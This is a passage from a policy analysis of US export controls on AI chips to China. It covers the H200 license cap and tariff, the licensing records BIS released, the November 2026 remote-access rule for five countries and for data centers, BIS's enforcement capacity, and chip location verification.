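The approvals cover both the H200 and the MI325X, and the cap applies to each product separately. If, for example, 800,000 of the approved chips were H200s and the other 79,868 were MI325Xs, Nvidia would need to ship 1.6 million H200s in the United States, and AMD would need to ship about 160,000 MI325Xs there. Nvidia could not make up a shortfall with AMD's sales or with its own sales of Blackwell chips. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so the cap would not allow any to be exported there.

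The count of American shipments runs from the chip's launch to the date of the license application. An older chip that once sold well in the United States therefore has a large allowance, even if Americans have stopped buying it. China could buy nearly all of a year's H200 production without breaking the cap if enough H200s had gone to American customers in earlier years. The cap keeps China's total stock of a model below America's, but it does not reserve half of current production for American buyers.

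*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the allowance for China at about 890,000 chips, based on American sales of slightly under two million H200s and MI325Xs in the previous year. CNAS estimated almost 900,000, more than twice the number it said Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

BIS's approvals equal 99 percent of the IAPS estimate. The match may be partly a coincidence, because IAPS combined two products and used one year of sales, while the rule treats products separately and counts sales from launch. Still, it suggests that BIS approved about as many chips as the cap allowed.

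### The 25 percent tariff

The government collects its 25 percent share of H200 sales to China through a tariff on imports into the United States. It can do so only because the chips pass through the country on their way to China. The manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A direct shipment from Taiwan to China would face a presumption of denial, and the laboratory test has to take place in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips, pay the tariff, have the lab test them and then export them to China.

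Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026. The Federal Register text, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses. It also bars importers from claiming a drawback, the refund of duties often available on goods that are later exported. In practice, the tariff falls on chips that are imported only to be re-exported.

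The roundabout method may have a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for license applications, but a tariff on imports is, at least in form, neither of these. The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips, and its main text never mentions China.

The tariff could also help enforcement. Importers must declare whether their chips are subject to it, so customs officers get a record of chips bound for China that BIS can compare with its licenses. But an importer can avoid the tariff by stating that the chips are for domestic use, and White & Case noted that the instructions did not specify how to prove this. An importer that lied would still need a license to export the chips, and applying for one would reveal the false statement.

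### What BIS approved by May 2026

License applications are normally confidential, but ECRA allows Congress to release them when secrecy would harm the national interest. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power to publish records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

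A BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, lists approvals for 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Companies had asked to export 3,444,160. In one application, filed in December 2025 before the rule existed, Nvidia sought to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the approved total. The remaining 608,000 or so were approved for buyers the committee did not highlight.

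BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, possibly because of the cap. To approve all 3.44 million, it would have needed American shipments of almost 6.9 million, more than three times the sales that IAPS assumed. At the sales IAPS assumed, BIS would have had to refuse most of the requested chips even if it had no concerns about the buyers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the approval rate as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

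All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. McGuire, a former US official, said these approvals cast doubt on whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". The listings are a fair reason to question the approvals, but they don't show that BIS broke its rule, which uses a different test. And the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report relayed by Inquisitr.

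The committee found that Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, called them "fake companies" and suspected they were smuggling fronts. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they had ties to sanctioned companies. Mast said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not say that it had. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Visiting an intermediary's office before approval could have tested that rating, but none of the nine certifications requires the exporter to show that an intermediary is a real business.

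BIS said several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said BIS appeared to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny".

### How many chips have shipped

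The records list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped", so apparently no approved chips had left for China as of May 11, 2026. According to J News Network, Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

In the quarter that ended on July 26, H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, Stan reported, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced these sales on November 17 and added that the company was "no longer shipping" such products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

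The total for the two quarters is less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 110,000 chips, or about one in eight of those approved. This estimate excludes AMD's shipments.

The halt may not last. In its August forecast for the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China, according to its results, but it then made $2.4 billion in such sales. Nvidia again assumes none in its latest forecast, but Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence of a halt than a cautious forecast.

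### Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases

The Chinese government has probably limited sales more than the American cap has. After Washington loosened its policy, Beijing told customs officers to block H200s and warned Chinese technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies but Beijing had not formally approved the imports.

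Beijing later let some chips in. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These figures are consistent with the estimate that at most about 110,000 chips were shipped.

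In the same report, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number does not fit with Nvidia's $3.3 billion, which would come to less than $5,500 per chip if it covered all of them. A year earlier, according to prices in the report, an eight-chip server sold on the mainland for about $37,000 per chip. Nvidia may not yet have recorded revenue for chips awaiting delivery, the sources may have been wrong about the number, or the chips may have reached Hong Kong without a license.

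American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips in a warehouse there have already been exported, even if Beijing never lets them cross to the mainland. If the 600,000 chips exist and Nvidia shipped them under license, it is too late to check about two-thirds of the approved chips before export.

Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, but Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, over ten times Nvidia's revenue from licensed H200s. If the cards need no license, as that description suggests, none of the nine certifications applies to them.

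## Licenses for five more countries and for data centers serving Chinese companies

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting chips in another country's data center and sending their work there over a network. They then need neither an American license nor Beijing's permission to import. Until November 2026, American export rules mostly allowed this. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

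Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to a Chinese company's operations anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Because the requirement depended on who owned the chips, an exporter needed a license to send H200s to Tencent's own data center in Malaysia, but Tencent could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

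The November 2026 rule largely closes this gap and requires licenses for AI chips going to five more countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment. The rule took effect on November 19, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is therefore weak evidence that BIS's own leaders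 had made chip enforcement a priority.

### Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Companies now need a license to export or reexport AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer chips within these countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the requirement on the grounds that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

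The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Amazon can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one to buy the same servers. Exporters must report shipments under this exclusion, according to Morrison Foerster, and must do so monthly, according to Stan. The reports should give BIS a regular record of chips going to American companies in the five countries.

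BIS can subpoena American companies' records at home, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. But ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor were American companies too. A smuggler could set up a Malaysian subsidiary of a small American firm and claim the exclusion for it. BIS would receive a report of the shipment, but someone would still have to notice that a company with no data center was buying servers.

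### How many chips reach the 12 million threshold

Under the second control, exporters need a license if they know that AI chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which includes China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means that the TPP of the chips involved adds up to more than 12 million.

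The number of chips needed to pass the threshold is 12 million divided by the TPP of one chip. For the H200, with its TPP of 15,832, the sum is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip passes it. That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. At the price of $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips would cost about $23 million.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000:

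12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3.

It takes only 334 of these chips, or 42 servers, to exceed the threshold. As chips get faster, the threshold will cover smaller installations unless BIS raises it.

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H200s, is low compared with what large Chinese technology companies use. By May 2026, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, almost 200 times the threshold if all of them were H200s. The threshold is also well below the 10 megawatts of capacity above which the May 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them need about half a megawatt, not counting the rest of the server and the cooling.

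An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among "linked data centers", because BIS adds up their computing power. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator's sites in Malaysia and Indonesia each provide 400 H200s to Chinese customers. Each site is below the threshold at about 6.3 million TPP, but if they are linked, their total of about 12.7 million exceeds it.

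The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This could help an operator comply, but it also points to a way around the rule. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in all, without any data center passing the threshold. Splitting the work this way would make it harder to train one large model, which needs fast connections between chips. It would hinder running finished models much less, because separate groups of chips can answer different users.

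### Later changes of use and services that already exist

A data center may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips and take some on a year later. If those customers' use then passes the threshold, the owner or operator needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. The seller is not responsible for a change it had no reason to expect, because its responsibility depends on what it knew when it made the sale.

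Chips also count toward the threshold when access is indirect, such as when a Malaysian data center rents them to a company in Singapore that rents them to a company in Beijing. Operators therefore have to ask who owns their customers and whether those customers resell computing power.

A supplier also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product. Export rules often exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but this exemption does not apply when the supplier knows the goods are for a use the new control prohibits.

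Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. BIS will review applications case by case. Under the rule, operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator, this may be a more serious threat than a fine, because BIS would struggle to collect a fine abroad but can tell American suppliers to stop selling to the operator.

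BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat". Companies therefore do not need a license for a common commercial use, but the exception is difficult to police. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops general AI models. The same chips can do both, so an inspector cannot determine which kind of work they are doing by counting them. The inspector would need usage records, and even those may identify only the customer.

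The rule also affects chip designers. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a controlled data center product unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is based in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have a powerful chip made abroad by describing it as harmless.

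### What investigators now have to prove

In the ALX case, the government had to show that the chips were really going to China, not Singapore. Under the new rule, BIS could bring a civil case over the same shipment using the export filing, proof of what the chips were, and a search of its own license records. Investigators who find H200s bound for a freight forwarder in Kuala Lumpur no longer have to trace them to China.

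| Transaction | Before the rule | Under the rule | Main evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A California reseller sends H200s to a Malaysian forwarder, which sends them to China | Illegal, but the government had to show that China was the real destination | Illegal without a license for Malaysia | US export filings and license records |
| A Malaysian company buys H200s for local customers | No license in practice | License required | US export filings and license records |
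| An American company equips its own data center in Malaysia for local customers | No license in practice | No license, but monthly reports | Missing or false reports |
| A Malaysian company rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Lawful, on Wiley's account | License required | Contracts and usage records in Malaysia |
| Two unlinked data centers in Japan each rent 700 H200s to the same Chinese company | Lawful, on Wiley's account | Apparently still lawful without a license | None, unless the sites are in fact linked |

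The change helps most with careless smugglers. A more careful smuggler can name a false buyer on a license application, much as one defendant in the case over servers for Thai companies allegedly signed a false certificate. The government would then have to prove the lie, but the application would give BIS a chance to check the buyer before the chips left. Prosecutors would still have to show that a smuggler acted willfully. That should be easier when the smuggler had no license for the country on the shipping label, because the defendant would struggle to claim ignorance of the destination.

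The license requirement should also make resale within the five countries easier to trace. A Malaysian company that sells its AI chips to another Malaysian company now needs a license, unless the buyer has an American parent. Previously, such a sale might have produced no record in the United States.

The data center control is much harder to enforce than the country requirement. BIS has to establish who used the chips, how many they used and what the seller or operator knew. Most of the evidence is in contracts, bills and usage records abroad, where BIS cannot compel anyone to produce it. An operator has good reason to cooperate if it wants to keep buying American chips, but less reason if it already has all the chips it needs.

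Both controls also bring many legitimate sales into the licensing system. A Singapore cloud company with no Chinese customers now needs a license to buy AI chips, and a Brazilian university may need one too. If BIS approves these sales with conditions, someone has to check that the buyers meet them. A license for a data center that serves Chinese companies would need especially close attention, since a customer can change what it does with rented chips within hours.

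### Objections to the choice of countries and the cost

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice. A busy port or a large data center industry does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

The prosecutions supply some of the missing evidence. Five of the six AI chip investigations that DOJ had made public by November involved actual or supposed buyers in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and the sixth involved a company in Southeast Asia, possibly in one of those three countries. The cases give much less reason to single out Brazil or Indonesia, though BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish. Taiwan figures in two of the cases but is not on the list. BIS may have left it off because Taiwan's own prosecutors have charged chip smugglers.

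Operators outside the United States will bear most of the cost. In *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026), an unnamed Thai industry source said these operators would need to pay for customer checks and staff who understood the regulations. Turning away customers could also leave some of their chips idle, and projects that depend on Chinese customers might be delayed. The source expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption, which could strengthen their position in Thailand. According to the article, analysts think companies wanting more certain access to the latest chips may switch to these three providers.

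This objection is largely right. Diversion is a reason to examine a small reseller closely, but the rule also burdens an established Thai company that has never dealt with a smuggler. BIS could reduce the damage by approving such companies quickly, or by giving them an exclusion that requires the same monthly reports. The advantage for American companies is limited, though, because they still need a license if their data centers, wherever located, provide more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

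Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A few days before the rule's release, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to a Reuters story cited in 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the American restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia.

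The rule came out shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, so it could become a subject of negotiation. Trump has softened an export penalty during trade talks with China before, in the ZTE case. Even if the rule stands, a Chinese company that loses its rented chips has alternatives. The Thai source thought Chinese cloud providers in Thailand might turn to Chinese-made processors.

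### Whether earlier data center deals were legal

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. The dispute could be expensive for companies because BIS can still fine them for honest mistakes made in the past few years.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says exporters already needed a license to send AI chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some of the earlier projects may have needed licenses that nobody obtained.

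The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are a strong counterargument. Wiley concludes from them that export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which chip exports required a license. BIS could answer that those opinions dealt with selling a service, and that exporting a chip with a particular Chinese user in mind is a different act. But if the old rules already covered these arrangements, it is hard to see why BIS needed a new control and gave existing operators 90 days to comply.

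Wiley's reading looks better for ordinary commercial rentals. Rentals involving models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction are different, because the May 2025 guidance had already warned sellers about those models. Criminal charges over ordinary rentals would be especially hard to prove, because a defendant could cite BIS's published opinions as a reason for thinking the rental was lawful.

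### Whether more licensing helps an agency with limited capacity

Bureaucracy Times also asked how much diversion new license requirements would prevent, compared with better enforcement of the existing ones. In the five countries, a license requirement also makes enforcement easier, because it removes the need to prove the hardest fact. But it does little good if nobody checks the export filings against the licenses, and the staff needed for that will also have many new applications to review.

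BIS is also relying on pressuring foreign governments. It wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List. These threats may persuade a government that has been ignoring smugglers, but they are less suited to Singapore, whose police investigated Megaspeed and said they got little help from Washington. Sharing evidence would harm the United States less than a trade dispute and would probably lead to more cases.

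### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign users' access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule is meant to cover much of the same activity without that power, by requiring a license to export or transfer the chips.

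The rule controls exports of chips, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting servers inside the United States. Moving servers from California to Texas, for example, is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology explained that the Act is meant to bring some foreign use of computing in the United States under export controls. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities more closely.

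The Act could also protect BIS against a legal challenge. When a Malaysian operator starts renting to a Chinese company, the chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a license. An operator could argue that it has transferred nothing and is only providing computing capacity, which BIS placed outside the regulations in 2009. Explicit authority over remote access would largely settle that argument.

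After passing the House, the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons support the Senate version. Unless the bill becomes law during the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

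## Why licensed trade needs more monitoring

Until January 2026, an investigator who found an H200 in a Chinese data center could be almost sure that somebody had broken American law. Nvidia introduced the chip after the controls began, and BIS by default denied licenses to export it to China. The investigator still had to find out who had shipped the chip and what they knew.

Licensing makes a chip's presence in China weaker evidence of smuggling. By late 2026, Nvidia had probably shipped up to 110,000 H200s to China legally. If smugglers had brought in as many, an H200 chosen at random there would be as likely to be legal as illegal. To tell them apart, investigators need each licensed chip's serial number, approved location, and authorized users. The inference still holds for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, because BIS continues to presume denial of license applications for them.

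A license also creates duties that continue after delivery, so BIS has to keep checking for as long as the chips are in use. A buyer could comply fully when the servers arrive, then violate the license three years later by renting them to a military contractor. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that owners can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that close ties between China's civilian and military industries make it hard to distinguish commercial from military use.

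This supports Morrison Foerster's claim that more licensed trade takes more resources to monitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made a similar point to Congress before the H200 decision. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) listed "a significant increase in exports under BIS licenses" among the reasons its work had grown.

### BIS's budget and staff

Congress has increased BIS's funding for over a decade, but much of the increase went to other work. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60 percent of the extra money came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on export controls against Russia and on a new office for protecting communications technology from foreign threats.

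The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress approved $235 million, the 23 percent increase Morrison Foerster mentioned, which implies about $191 million the year before. Congress set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the AI chip controls. The administration has since asked for far more (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026; Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

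| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million | Torres |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million | Kessler |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 | Kessler |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 | Kessler |

The $10 million for AI chips would pay for few people. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the pay and benefits of an additional BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so the money would cover about 41 people. Agents and overseas officers cost more. According to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*, BIS wants $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 more officers abroad, or roughly $460,000 per post. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people to work on chip cases worldwide, including smuggling cases unrelated to licenses.

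Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The 2025 budget submission reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. A former agent said most field offices have about 10 to 12 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025). At the average workload, an office of 12 would have more than 300 open cases.

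An agency asking for money has reason to describe its staff as overworked. More agents would also achieve little if managers held up their inquiries, as CBS's sources alleged. Outsiders can't easily estimate how many people BIS needs to monitor H200 buyers, because the bureau has no long-term workforce plan, according to the GAO, and works out its needs one budget at a time.

In April 2026, Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Kessler's figures seem to support him, since BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The administration's claim of an eighteen-fold increase evidently comes from comparing these two years, which leaves out 2023, when BIS fined Seagate $300 million.

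Fines are a poor way to fund monitoring, though. An officer who visits a data center in Shenzhen and finds no violations brings in no fines, so a bureau that expects its staff to cover their own costs has little reason to send anyone there.

### What the January 2026 rule counted

In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security predicted 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, or 17 minutes per application. This looks low even for paperwork, because an exporter has to make nine certifications.

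The 28.3-hour estimate also doesn't measure how much work monitoring takes. BIS made it under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which concerns the time that people outside government spend on federal forms. It therefore excludes the time officials spend screening remote users, checking sales figures or visiting sites.

For comparison, the Chip Security Act is a bill that would make exporters track AI chips abroad. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to carry it out, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Their listed tasks are writing regulations, processing applications, looking for unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, and do not include inspections in China.

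### Checks inside China

China's commerce ministry has to agree to an end-use check, and its officials normally come along. The buyer therefore knows about the check in advance, and Beijing can postpone a visit it doesn't want.

BIS adopted a policy in October 2022 to discourage such delays. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. A company that depends on American goods then has a strong reason to ask its government to allow the visit. But a buyer whose servers are missing may have up to four months to bring them back or, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did, fill the racks with dummies.

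AI data centers are more sensitive than most sites. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that stricter checks on customers can raise a country's counterintelligence concerns. Chinese officials may well see an American inspector in Tencent's server halls as a spy. Several of the license conditions also concern who uses the chips over a network, which even a successful check does not show.

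### How many checks would find diversion

Suppose 5 percent of licensed sites were diverting chips and BIS visited sites at random. Each visit would have a 95 percent chance of landing on an honest site, so the chance that *n* visits all miss is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverting site, BIS needs

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means 59 visits.

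The calculation assumes that there are many sites, that BIS really does choose at random and that a visit to a diverting site always exposes it. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of many sites divert chips, and every visit to one exposes it | 59 |
| The same, but there are only 60 sites, three of them diverting | 38 |
| 1 percent of many sites divert chips | 299 |
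| 5 percent divert chips, but a visit exposes it only half the time | 119 |
| Beijing or the buyers can keep officers away from every diverting site | No number is enough |

The 60-site case may be the most realistic for now. BIS had approved 21 applications by May 2026, so 60 sites would be about three per approved application. With so few sites, BIS could consider visiting them all.

BIS has enough staff to make 59 visits. Kessler gave no figure for end-use checks in China or anywhere else, but one officer making a visit a week would finish in 59 weeks. The visits would take a noticeable share of the time of BIS's 25 enforcement officials abroad, who cover every kind of controlled item in every country. Getting Beijing to accept dozens of visits to sites that BIS picked at random would be much harder. If Chinese officials can influence which sites are picked, the calculation no longer applies.

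Finding one diverting site is also a modest goal. If 5 percent of 1,000 sites were diverting chips, 59 random visits would expose about three of them on average and miss about 47. BIS would have to repeat the visits too, since an owner can move chips after the officer leaves. Random visits are most useful for estimating how common diversion is. To catch particular offenders, BIS would do better to start with suspicious buyers, such as those that order through an intermediary with an empty office.

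### What a license tells BIS

Licensing also gives BIS information that it could not get under a ban. A licensed buyer has to disclose much of what a smuggler's customer keeps from the American government, such as where its data center is and who rents its chips. BIS then has names to check and someone to question if a chip goes missing.

The government also has leverage over the buyer. If the buyer wants more chips, BIS can refuse the next license application, and Commerce can suspend or revoke an existing license. This leverage is greatest when the exporter delivers in batches and BIS checks each batch before allowing the next, because revoking a license after the last delivery does not bring the chips back.

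The threat to withhold H200s is also weaker because the Chinese government is telling companies to buy fewer of them. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that each additional layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American companies have influence over China's AI industry, because it gives buyers another reason to switch to domestic chips. BIS can therefore demand only as much monitoring as buyers will accept to get the chips.

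These advantages don't undermine Morrison Foerster's claim, because a customer list helps only if someone checks it. Licensing makes each inquiry easier to start, but it also gives BIS many more buyers to inquire about.

### Reports from sellers and independent audits

BIS could have others do some of the monitoring. The cheapest way is to require sellers and buyers to report regularly where the chips are, so that officials need to investigate only reports that are missing or don't match. The November 2026 rule already requires this of American companies that equip data centers in five countries.

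The version of the Chip Security Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would go further by letting Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Commerce could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips to supply this information, and could order companies to tell BIS when a check fails or someone appears to have tampered with it.

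Such a register would help investigators distinguish licensed chips from smuggled ones, provided the entries were true. A dishonest buyer can report that its chips are still in the rack when they are not. The seller may not know the report is false, and has little reason to scrutinize a good customer.

Independent auditors would be harder to fool, because they could visit regularly, switch on the servers and read each chip's identity electronically instead of from a sticker. The amendment allows periodic audits at the buyer's site as one way to comply. In China, however, an auditor needs much the same permission as an American officer. Chinese law may also restrict what the auditor can send home. The amendment directs Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data localization laws, which require certain data to stay in the country. An auditor paid by the buyer also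 has a reason to avoid offending the buyer.

The amendment would also accept periodic attestations, which are signed statements that all the chips are accounted for. The signer would have to be an American company, its subsidiary or another party that Commerce considers reliable. If the signer is an American company, Commerce would also have to find that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips. Attestation suits Amazon's data center in Malaysia much better than Tencent's in Shenzhen, where no American company controls the chips after the sale.

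### How a location check works

The third method in the amendment is a location check based on a ping, a short message that tests how quickly a computer replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, pings the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer nearby.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, the chip can be no farther away than

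200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply to a landmark in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers of that landmark. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. It could not be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would have to cover roughly 2,600 kilometers and take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Smugglers can also make a nearby chip seem distant by adding delay. They can't remove delay, so the only way to make a distant chip seem close is to extract its key and put a copy in a computer near the landmark. If they disconnect the chip, the landmark can detect only that it has stopped replying.

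Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group said early prototypes of location checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles. With that margin of error, the checks could mistakenly flag legitimate chips near a border and miss some smuggled ones. The members therefore saw the checks as a way to decide which chips to investigate first, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country. That would help a bureau with 45 cases and leads per agent.

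Location checks are mainly a tool against smuggling from third countries, and are much less useful for monitoring licensed chips in China. A ping might confirm that an H200 is still somewhere around Shenzhen, but not which building it is in, who is renting it or what model they are training. If an internet company moved its licensed chips to a military laboratory across the city, the replies would look the same. The checks would help with licensed trade chiefly by freeing agents from other work.

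### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has already built much of the technology. Its software can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The software uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing, rather than GPS. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reported that it would estimate location from communication delays, as in the method above. The same article said resellers in Asia remove physical trackers before sending hardware on, a tactic that would not work against a function built into the chip's own software.

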